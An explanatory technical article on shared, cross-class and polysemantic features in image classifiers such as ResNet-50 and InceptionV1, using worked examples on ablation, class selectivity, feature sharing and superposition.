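# Polysemantic and cross-class features in image classifiers

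## What a shared feature is, and how it reaches the class scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "church", "truck" or "tabby cat". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. During training, the network learns to respond to patterns called features, such as a texture, a wheel or a dog's head. The classifier scores each class by adding up evidence from these features, then picks the class with the highest score.

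Many features raise or lower the scores of several classes. Some respond to one visual concept that the classes share, such as the wheels on automobiles and trucks. Others respond to things with nothing visible in common, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Both kinds make it harder to correct a network by hand, because weakening a feature to fix one class can change the accuracy of others.

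### From an image to a class score

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers often train on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values, usually 224 by 224. The first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers in the same way. Each map is called a channel, and "unit" can mean either a channel or a single neuron in a fully connected layer. A unit's output is called its activation. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe units in low layers that detect textures or shapes and units in high layers that detect dog heads or bicycle wheels.

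The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over all its positions, and the resulting 2,048 numbers are the activations of the penultimate layer. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a 2026 paper that examines convolutional networks of several designs, takes its feature vectors from this layer because the features there are high-level but still separate from the class scores. Vision transformers, the other common design, process an image as a set of patches, but they also usually end with one vector and a linear layer.

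Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, accordingly treat a network as two parts, a deep feature extractor and a linear decision layer. The second part fits on one line. For class i,

z_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i

Here x_j is the activation of penultimate unit j, w_ij is the learned weight from that unit to class i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. z_i is the class score, or logit. Finally, the softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

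An invented classifier with four units, three classes and zero biases shows the sum at work:

| Class | Wheel | Curved roof | Cargo bed | Fur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automobile | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Truck | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Suppose a photograph of a car gives activations of 1.0 for wheel, 0.8 for curved roof, 0.1 for cargo bed and 0 for fur. The automobile score is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 3.1. The truck score is 1.35 and the cat score is −1.95, so the classifier predicts "automobile". The margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is 3.1 − 1.35 = 1.75.

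### Why sharing is the normal case

A row of this table holds everything that counts towards one class. A column holds one unit's weight for every class, and the wheel column has no zero in it. (Some papers store the matrix the other way round. In *Fix your classifier* (2018) the columns are the classes.)

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) examines the weights of a trained digit classifier one digit at a time, and the same neurons recur across digits. Neuron 3 counts for the digits 3 and 6 and against 9. Neuron 8 counts for 0 and against 3, and neuron 5 counts against 0, 1 and 6.

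In ResNet-50 each column has 1,000 entries, and as Wong and colleagues note, a standard decision layer uses all 2,048 features for every class. Nothing in ordinary training specifically drives a weight to exactly zero. Many of the weights are small, but together they carry a lot of usable evidence. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. When they kept everything except those ten, it was 55.2%.

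They also fitted a new decision layer under a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and found that about 20 features per class were enough, with only a small loss of accuracy. Twenty features for each of 1,000 classes makes 20,000 connections. There are at most 2,048 features, so each one is still shared by nearly ten classes on average.

Some features are exclusive to one class, but only particular conditions produce many of them. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) discusses PIP-Net, an interpretable classifier that combines many features with a strong preference for few connections. Many of its features connect to only one class or very few, and become detectors of the class itself. Having fewer features than classes leads to sharing instead. The QPM model typically describes 200 bird species with 50 features, using five per species, so each feature serves 20 species on average.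 An earlier model with a similar design, presented in *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a 2,048-feature baseline on four datasets. Those datasets involve fine distinctions between similar classes, which is probably where sharing features reduces accuracy least.

### One unit, or a direction across many

So far each feature has been one unit, but the essay *Zoom In* defines features more broadly as directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. It treats a single neuron as a special case that is often convenient.

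The same arithmetic works for a direction as for a single unit. Let a direction have components v_j and length 1. The feature's activation is then a = Σ_j v_j x_j. Removing the feature means subtracting a·v_j from each x_j, which lowers the score of class i by a times Σ_j w_ij v_j. That last sum is the direction's weight for class i, so a direction has its own column of weights, with one entry per class. In the invented classifier, a direction with 0.6 on the wheel unit and 0.8 on the cargo-bed unit has a weight of 0.4 for automobile, 2.4 for truck and −1.3 for cat, so it counts toward both vehicle classes, but much more toward truck.

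The evidence is mixed on whether units or directions give the better description. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, point out that single units may then respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns, which makes explanations in terms of units worse. But unit axes are not arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a single unit generally did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a single direction after a random rotation of the layer's units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network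 that researchers train to find feature directions. This result may not hold for image classifiers.

### Activation, effect and need

Three questions about a feature require different kinds of evidence: what activates it, which class scores it changes, and whether a class needs it. People often treat these as one question, but answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

To find out what makes a feature active, researchers usually collect the images or image patches that activate it most. These images show what the feature responds to, but not how it affects the class scores. A unit can be strongly active on pictures of a class and still have a negative weight for that class.

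At the penultimate layer, unit j adds exactly w_ij x_j to the score of class i. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, collect these products into an "attribution vector" for each class and compare classes by how similar their vectors are. A unit in an earlier layer has no fixed weight for each class, because its influence passes through all the later layers and can vary with the image. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, approximate a channel's effect at any layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation.

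The effect here is on scores, not probabilities. The difference matters because a class can lose probability either when the evidence for it falls or when a rival's score rises. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) illustrates this with a photograph of an elephant. The evidence behind the scores of three elephant subspecies looked much alike, while the evidence behind their probabilities was concentrated on the ears, which distinguish one subspecies from the others.

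Ablation tests whether a class needs a feature by removing the feature and measuring accuracy again. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) clamp a unit's activation to zero. They also tried clamping it to its average value, which did more harm. Zhou and colleagues set the unit's own weights and bias to zero and record accuracy separately for every class. Separate records are essential because removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

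Ablating the wheel unit for the same car photograph lowers the automobile score from 3.1 to 1.1, but the classifier still predicts "automobile". The truck score falls by the same amount, while the cat score, which the wheel unit was lowering, rises to −0.45. Cat is now the runner-up, so automobile's lead over the runner-up shrinks only from 1.75 to 1.55. In this classifier, the wheel unit helps distinguish automobiles and trucks from cats, but not from each other. Wei and colleagues make this point more generally, saying that a feature shared by two classes is useful for separating either of them from the rest.

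Now suppose the car is covered with a furry blanket. The wheel activation is still 1.0, but curved roof falls to 0.2, cargo bed to 0, and fur rises to 0.4. The scores are 2.1 for automobile, 1.6 for truck and −0.8 for cat, so the classifier is still correct. Ablating the wheel feature changes the scores to 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7, so the classifier predicts "cat" instead.

The wheel feature had the same activation and the same weights in both photographs. The first photograph was still classified correctly after the ablation because the curved roof was enough on its own. This is called redundancy, meaning that the remaining features are enough to recognise the class when one is removed. Redundancy can also come from duplication. Morcos and colleagues remark that a network with spare capacity could copy the information in one direction into several others. A large weight is therefore poor evidence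 that the network needs a feature to recognise the class. *SALVE* (2025) reports an example from a trained network, in which a tower feature is active on both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it lowers accuracy mainly for the pumps.

### Monosemantic, polysemantic and cross-class

The terms "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" describe what activates a feature. A monosemantic feature responds to one visual concept, while a polysemantic feature responds to two or more visually unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

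A cross-class feature raises or lowers the scores of two or more classes. Wei and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for features that classes have in common, and call a feature that belongs to one class "class-specific". Taken literally, the wider definition covers practically every unit in a standard penultimate layer, so researchers need a cut-off. Hesse and colleagues count a channel as relevant to a class if its share of the attribution to that class's score exceeds a set threshold on a large enough fraction of the class's training images.

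The two distinctions are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Matters mainly to one class | Matters to several classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monosemantic | Antlers, for deer | Wheels, for automobile and truck |
| Polysemantic | Feathers and ink bottles in one unit, for quill (invented) | Digital clocks and cauliflowers in one channel |

Hesse and colleagues found the clock-and-cauliflower channel in a real ResNet-50. It is in the same column as the wheel, and you could not tell the two apart from a list of the classes each one affects. Hesse and colleagues therefore treat relevance to two classes only as a reason to suspect that a channel is polysemantic. Such a channel may respond to several concepts, or to a single concept that the classes share, as with different breeds of dog.

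### The class selectivity index

A common way to put a number on how closely a unit is tied to one class is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (mean activation on the class − mean activation on the others) / (sum of the two means)

A convolutional channel's activation is its average over the whole map. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) specifies that it takes this average after the non-linearity, which typically sets negative values to zero. Morcos and colleagues compute the index for the class with the highest mean, so it runs from 0 (equally active on all classes) to 1 (active on one class only). Zhou and colleagues compute it for every class, so it can be negative.

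Suppose a wheel unit has mean activations of 0.9 on automobiles, 0.9 on trucks, and 0.1 each on ships, cats and deer. For automobile, the mean over the other four classes is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, so the index is (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. The index for truck is also 0.5, and the index for cat is (0.1 − 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5), or about −0.67. If the unit's mean activation were 0.9 on automobiles and 0.1 on every other class, its index for automobile would be 0.8.

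With five classes, sharing clearly lowers the index, from 0.8 to 0.5. With 1,000 classes, it barely lowers it. If two classes have a mean of 0.9 and the other 998 have 0.1, the index is 0.799, compared with 0.800 when only one class has a mean of 0.9. A high score on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a unit serves only one class. A low score is ambiguous too, since a unit with a little information about every class also gets one, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. The formula includes neither the content of the images nor the weights, so a clock-and-cauliflower unit with the same averages as the wheel unit would get the same score.

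Averages can also hide how unreliable a unit is. A mean of 0.9 on automobiles might come from an activation of 9 on one automobile in ten and 0 on the other nine. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several selectivity measures on units of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and judged that the one based on class means gave misleadingly high estimates. The most selective units missed many images of their supposed class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

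## One visual concept that serves several classes

A computer screen and a poster are both rectangles, so a single detector for edges in a rectangular arrangement can help find either one. The example comes from research on object detection that predates today's deep networks. Researchers usually trained a separate detector for each kind of object and ran all of them over the image, so the computation required grew in proportion to the number of kinds. In *Sharing features for multiclass object detection* (2004), Torralba, Murphy and Freeman instead trained the detectors together and let them share features. The journal version, *Sharing Visual Features for Multiclass and Multiview Object Detection* (2007), extends the work and tests it on 21 classes.

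### How boosting picks a feature for a group of classes

Each detector adds up the outputs of many simple rules called stumps. A stump compares one feature of an image patch to a threshold and outputs a number a if the feature is above it, or b if it isn't. Boosting trains the detector by adding stumps one at a time. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples that the detector still gets wrong, so those examples have more influence on the choice of the next stump.

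In the joint version, each round also picks a group of classes S that will share the new stump:

h(v, c) = a if c is in S and v_f > θ
h(v, c) = b if c is in S and v_f ≤ θ
h(v, c) = k_c if c is not in S

Here v_f is the value of feature f in patch v, θ is the threshold, and k_c is a constant for class c. The procedure fits the best stump for each candidate group and keeps the group with the smallest total error:

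J = Σ_c Σ_i w_i^c (z_i^c − h(v_i, c))²

The label z_i^c is +1 if example i belongs to class c and −1 if it doesn't, and w_i^c is the example's current weight in the detector for class c.

Since J adds up the errors of all the classes, the stump that minimises it may not be the best one for any single class. Torralba and colleagues explain that a shared stump fits each class in the group less well than a stump made for that class alone, but reduces the error of more classes at once. The constant k_c guards against classes sharing a feature that doesn't help them. Most patches are negative examples for any given class, so even a useless stump could lower the error by being biased towards "no". A class outside the group already gets that benefit from k_c, so adding it to the group lowers J only if the feature itself helps.

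One example of this sharing uses three clouds of points on a plane, one per class, surrounded by background points, with a budget of eight stumps. Three stumps served all three classes, two served classes 1 and 2, and one served classes 2 and 3. Classes 1 and 3 each had one stump of their own. Class 2 had none, so its detector consisted entirely of shared stumps.

The groups can overlap in ways that no tree can represent. The characters R and b share a vertical line on the left, R and 3 share a crescent at the top right, and b and 3 share a semicircle at the bottom right. Any tree would have to pair two of them first and lose the features they share with the third. Searching all possible groups takes a lot of computation, because 21 classes have more than two million of them. Torralba and colleagues therefore also used a greedy search, whose computation grows with the square of the number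 of classes, and found that its results were very close to those of the exhaustive search on artificial data.

On the 21 real classes, the number of features needed for a given level of performance grew roughly logarithmically with the number of classes under joint training, but linearly under separate training. Under logarithmic growth, going from 10 classes to 20 adds about as many features as going from 5 to 10 did, while under linear growth it adds twice as many. Joint training also chose generic, edge-like features, while separate training chose more object-specific ones. Twenty-one classes are too few to show that the logarithmic trend would continue to 1,000.

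### Broad groups first, single classes later

A neural network has no step that picks a group of classes. All the classes read the same penultimate layer, and sharing comes out of the way training adjusts that layer. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. For an image of class y, this loss pushes the activation of unit j in proportion to

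w_yj − Σ_i p_i w_ij

where p_i is the probability that the network currently gives class i. In words, the push is the correct class's weight minus the average weight over all classes, with likelier classes counting for more.

In the invented classifier, the wheel unit has weights of 2.0 for automobile, 2.0 for truck and −1.5 for cat. Suppose that early in training a car photograph gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these classes. The average weight under these probabilities is 1.3, so the push is 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 upwards. A truck photograph with the first two probabilities swapped gives the same push. Photographs of both classes therefore train one wheel detector, which gets more examples than a detector for car wheels alone would.

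Once the network has ruled out "cat", the average weight is 2.0 and the push disappears. The network still has to learn to tell a car from a truck, and the wheel unit can't help with that. This suggests that a network should learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, at least where broad features are easy to find.

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, observed this order directly. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet and recorded which classes it confused after each epoch, or pass through the training data. After one epoch, it largely separated natural objects from artifacts. Subgroups appeared in the second epoch, and by the end most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups. In the finished networks they examined, more than 98% of errors were between two natural objects or two artifacts. The training labels named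 only the 1,000 classes and did not include these groups.

Alsallakh and colleagues found the same order across layers when they trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. Early layers could separate the broad groups almost as well as the output layer, but finer groups needed deeper layers. They also searched GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, for units that respond consistently to wheeled vehicles and little to anything else. They found none in an early layer and several in a later one. They found no unit that clearly separated "devices" from other classes, probably because devices vary too much in appearance.

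They also used the grouping to train AlexNet again, adding branches that predicted an image's broad group from the earlier layers and removing them after training. The error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. Features that serve a whole group evidently improve accuracy, and ordinary training had not made full use of them.

### How many units belong to one class

The opposite of a shared feature is what neuroscientists call a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one specific thing, such as your grandmother's face. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, looked for the equivalent among the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network. Their test was strict, since a cat filter had to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. Of the 20 object classes they used, only a few,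 such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had filters that came close.

A linear classifier needed 15 filters to reach 90% of its full performance on "person", 20 on "cat", and 100 each on "cow" and "sofa". Most classes needed around 30 to 40.

A class can need many filters without sharing them with other classes, but the classes that Agrawal and colleagues studied do share many of their most useful filters. The researchers listed the 50 most useful filters for each of 20 classes and reported little overlap between the lists, although related classes had more in common. Even so, the lists have 1,000 places to fill from only 256 filters, so a filter appears on almost four lists on average. The average pair of lists therefore has to overlap by at least 15%, compared with about 20% for lists drawn at random.

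The amount of sharing also depends on how the network was trained. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared two sets of ResNet-50 weights distributed with PyTorch. The class that contributed most to a feature's total activation accounted for an average of 0.6% of it with the older weights and 7.4% with the newer ones. A sparse decision layer on the newer features reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with an average of 1.1 features per class. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has enough features for roughly one detector per class, and some training recipes evidently produce this. Findings from AlexNet may therefore overstate the amount of sharing in a newer network.

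### Which other classes matter

In practice, each ImageNet class competes with very few of the other 999. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) studied this in DINOv3, a vision transformer with seven billion parameters. They replaced the usual decision layer with a prototype classifier, which averages the feature vectors of each class and scores a new image by how strongly its vector points in the direction of each average.

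An image's strongest rival is the wrong class with the highest score. Each class has about 1,300 images, and on average only 67 different classes appeared as the strongest rival across them. An average of 14.4 rivals covered 90% of the images, and a single rival covered more than half. In three other vision models, covering 90% took between 13.9 and 14.2 rivals.

A class's rivals can be ranked by how much the class's images vary in the direction of each rival's average. When the classifier chose among only the correct class and its top six rivals, its accuracy was within 3% of its accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

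Many of these rival classes are look-alikes, but some are things that appear in the same photographs. The top five for king crab are three other crabs, American lobster, and plate. For flute, they are four other wind instruments and stage, and for orange, they are four other fruits and grocery store. For leopard, they are three big cats, followed by impala and tusker, which look little like a leopard but probably appear against similar backgrounds.

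An experiment by Avidan and colleagues helps explain why classifiers confuse crabs with plates. They kept each class's average fixed and randomly rotated its images' deviations from that average. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, so the averages were already far enough apart, and the errors came from individual images that deviated towards another class. For example, crabs and plates look different, but a photograph of a crab served on a plate contains evidence for both classes, and ImageNet gives it only one label.

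These numbers are for the prototype classifier, and a trained decision layer could behave differently. Across the 15 vision models tested, a trained linear classifier was on average 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the prototype classifier. Largely the same classes were hard for both methods, with a correlation of 0.87 across classes. The count of rivals would probably be roughly similar with trained weights, though the study did not test this.

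For a leopard, then, a detector for spotted coats helps against impalas but much less against jaguars, which also have spots.

### Shared appearance, shared parts and shared background

Leopards and jaguars look similar in most ways, including shape, coat and pose. When two classes are this similar, most features active on one are also active on the other, so the classifier has to distinguish them by the remaining features. Baby, boy and girl are also similar classes, and a sparse autoencoder can have one latent for all three.

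Automobiles and trucks share a part but differ elsewhere. Textures and colours also appear in classes that have nothing else in common. Alsallakh and colleagues describe the four units most relevant to "strawberry" in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. One responds to red objects, two respond to dots and bumps, and one responds to natural objects with a triangular outline. None of the four detects strawberries by itself, and the class depends on their combination. Unripe strawberries and black-and-white photographs of strawberries don't activate the red unit, and the network often misclassified them.

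Classes can also share a background feature, which is not part of the objects themselves. Alsallakh and colleagues found that background features help distinguish groups such as fishes and geological formations. A water detector, for example, can raise the scores of many fish classes. However, it can also raise them when there is no fish in the picture, and it doesn't help when someone is holding the fish on a riverbank. A wheel detector is less prone to this problem because wheels are part of a car and usually appear with it.

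TravelingBirds is an artificial dataset that tests for this weakness. In the training images, each bird species always appears in front of one type of scene. In the test images the scenes are random, so a classifier that has learned to rely on them misidentifies birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues improved accuracy on the dataset by favouring features that tend to peak near the centre of the image, where the bird usually is.

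The same feature can detect the main object for one class and the background for another. For example, a plate detector responds to the main object in a picture of a plate, but to part of the background in a picture of a king crab.

Some cases are borderline. Alsallakh and colleagues found units that respond strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, which they attribute to a pose the two groups share. By that account each unit has one meaning, the shared pose, although someone who saw only a grid of truck and cow images would probably say it had two.

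### When a shared feature counts against a class

The wheel unit in the invented classifier has a weight of −1.5 for cat. The negative sign alone does not show that the classifier has learned something about cats, because a unit's weight for one class affects the prediction only relative to its weights for the other classes. Adding the same number to all of them raises every score equally, so the winning class and the probabilities stay the same. For example, wheel weights of 2.0, 2.0 and −1.5 are equivalent to 3.5, 3.5 and 0.

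Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favors the one of these equivalent versions in which a unit's weights average zero, because that version has the smallest sum of squares. Here, the weights would be about 1.17, 1.17 and −2.33. A feature that counts as evidence for some classes will then have negative weights for others, even if those classes have no special relationship to it.

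Low activation can still be informative about a class. *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues, 2017) compares how active each feature is on images of one class and on images of all the others. The measure runs from 1, when the feature is always more active on the class, to −1, when it is always less active. In the convolutional layers, positive and negative values were about equally common and strong.

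Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out that the most negative features for a class depend on the other classes. If the only classes are whale and clownfish, the most negative features for "whale" would be the orange patterns that mark a clownfish. Wheels would provide no information, because both classes lack them.

A real case comes from a dataset of 200 bird species. One unit of a network trained on ImageNet responds to colourful flying animals on branches, so it is active on many of the birds. Its activation was unusually low for four species that live near water and have dull colours. This shows that the missing colour could help identify the four species, but not that a particular classifier uses it, because the measurements cover activations and not the weights of a decision layer.

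### Describing each class by five shared features

QPM, the classifier by Norrenbrock and colleagues, does without negative weights altogether. Each class has exactly five features out of 50, every one of them counts equally, and there is no bias:

z_i = Σ_{j in S_i} x_j

S_i is the set of five features for class i, and no two classes may have the same set. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50, far more than enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a different set. Each feature then serves 100 of those classes on average.

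An optimisation program chooses the 50 features from an ordinary network and assigns them to classes. It favours features whose activation correlates with their assigned classes and avoids selecting two features that correlate with the same classes. The assignment then stays fixed while the rest of the network trains for another 40 epochs, so that each feature can adapt to its classes.

With ResNet-50 the restriction cost between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy:

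| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-50 | QPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (200 species) | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.2% |

Q-SENN, an earlier model by the same group, allows negative weights and scored 74.3% on ImageNet. In this comparison, counting features against a class made almost no difference to accuracy. This is only a rough test, because the two models also differ in other ways.

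QPM scores each class with a simple sum of features, which makes it easy to see what separates two classes because the features they share cancel out. Rottweiler and Doberman share four features, and the fifth feature of each responds to the head. When a Doberman's head is hidden, the model can mistake the dog for a Rottweiler. However, QPM was forced to share features between classes, so this example shows what training can achieve rather than what an ordinary network does.

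Even under these rules, the features don't all have one meaning. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a QPM feature is "locally monosemantic" and "globally polysemantic", meaning that it responds to one concept among similar classes but to several over the whole dataset. They reason that a response to something unrelated does harm only when it helps a class that already has a high score. If it raises the scores of classes that were far behind, the prediction doesn't change. A feature can therefore have a second meaning among distant classes with little harm. The short lists of rivals that Avidan and colleagues found would leave a lot of room for such second meanings.

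The evidence for the hypothesis comes from one feature, and Norrenbrock and colleagues call it anecdotal. The bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird share four of their five features, and the bronzed cowbird's red eye distinguishes them. Among images of these two species, the red-eye feature was more active when annotators had marked a red eye, by almost four times its average activation. The difference shrank as Norrenbrock and colleagues included less similar species, and over the whole dataset the feature was no longer a clear sign of a red eye. They attribute this to the feature's responses to other concepts. The difference would also shrink if the feature missed the red eyes of other species, and this measure alone can't separate the two explanations.

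## One feature that responds to unrelated things

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presents this unit as polysemantic, but at first sight it could have a single meaning, because cat faces and the fronts of cars are both roughly symmetrical and have two shiny round spots side by side. If the unit detected pairs of shiny spots, it would be a shared feature like the wheel detector, but for a less obvious concept.

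Researchers can test explanations like this by generating images. They start from random noise, calculate how each pixel affects the unit's activation, change the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeat. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph of a car also contains a road and a sky. But one generated image usually shows only one of the things that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) therefore describes generating several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them.

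For the cat-and-car unit, this produced cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* reports that the unit responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. A detector for pairs of shiny spots should have produced the same two spots in different surroundings, and furry legs have no such pair.

The same method can also reveal a property shared by images that seem unrelated. For another InceptionV1 unit, a single generated image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated varied images, some had no eyes, and fur texture was the main thing they shared. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The shared texture explains why the unit responds to both dogs and the spoon.

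A unit can also respond to several views of one thing. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate units, then combines them in a unit that responds to both. Researchers call such units "multifaceted", a term that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces to a 2016 paper. The cat-and-car unit seems to be both multifaceted and polysemantic, since cats and foxes resemble each other and cars resemble neither.

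Generated images can also mislead, because the penalty for similarity sometimes adds things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. Researchers therefore check them against photographs, but a small set of photographs can miss something the unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers, although the nine images that activate it most contain none.

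Failing to find a common property doesn't prove that there isn't one. *Zoom In* describes units that puzzled researchers until they found that the units respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. A shared grid of lines might explain why a unit mentioned in *Feature Visualization* responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. The evidence that the cat-and-car unit responds to unrelated things is stronger because the images generated for it contain details specific to each animal or object.

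### A car detector spread over dog units

*Zoom In* also follows a car detector from one layer of InceptionV1 to the next. In layer mixed4c, a single unit detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this signal across several units that mainly detect dogs, though it could have kept the signal in one unit.

Later layers can still tell dogs from cars by combining these units. Suppose a dog activates four units, A, B, C and D, with a value of 1 each, while a car activates only A and C. A later unit that computes A − B + C − D outputs 2 for a car and 0 for a dog, and one that computes B + D outputs 0 for a car and 2 for a dog. This works even when both are in the picture, because four units are more than enough for two features. If there are more features than units, later layers can't recover every combination exactly.

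*Zoom In* argues that mixing dogs and cars is "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a clean car detector and could have kept it. The essay suggests that spreading the car signal frees units for more important tasks and does little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

The first part of this argument is convincing because the network could separate cars from dogs, so the mixture did not come from an inability to tell them apart. The evidence for the second part is weaker. ImageNet has about a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many units for them, so even a car signal spread at random would reach many dog units.

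Mixed units make it harder to follow a network's computation through its weights. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) treat this kind of interference as a central obstacle to explaining how a network behaves in general, not just on one example.

### Two features in one dimension

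Nobody has a list of the true features of InceptionV1 to compare with its units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data with known features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear. It is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

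h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and b contains one bias per feature. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store feature 1 and drop feature 2, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2. A positive h then means feature 1, and a negative h means feature 2. The network reconstructs the input exactly if only one feature is active, but two active features partly cancel. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.6 give h = 0.2, which the network reconstructs as 0.2 and 0.

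Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. If the network drops feature 2 and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the features in opposite directions, the expected loss is p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss from dropping one | Loss from sharing the dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
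| 1.0 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing gives four times the loss of dropping one feature when both are always active, but about a ninth of the loss when each is active a tenth of the time. The two losses are equal when each feature is active with probability p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size and also found an abrupt switch between storing one feature and storing both.

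The ReLU is needed because without it, a negative h would give feature 1 a negative value when it should be zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that any linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained part shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

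### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained the network to represent five features of different importance in only two dimensions. With no sparsity, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes full representation, in which the network stores every feature, from partial representation, in which the stored features overlap but some features are missing.

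When five feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first coordinates of the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. These are the first unit's responses to the five features. The first unit is polysemantic because it responds strongly to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5, all with positive values. The images that activate it most strongly would probably show only feature 1.

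The same five numbers are also the readouts when feature 1 is fully active and the others are absent. The network reads a feature by multiplying h by that feature's direction, and here h is simply the direction of feature 1. The correct readouts would be 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The ReLU removes the two negative false signals, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two positive ones. The table shows each readout before and after the bias and ReLU:

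| Feature | Only 1 active | 1 and 2 active | 1 and 3 active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 → 0 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | 0.19 → 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 → 0 | −1.62 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

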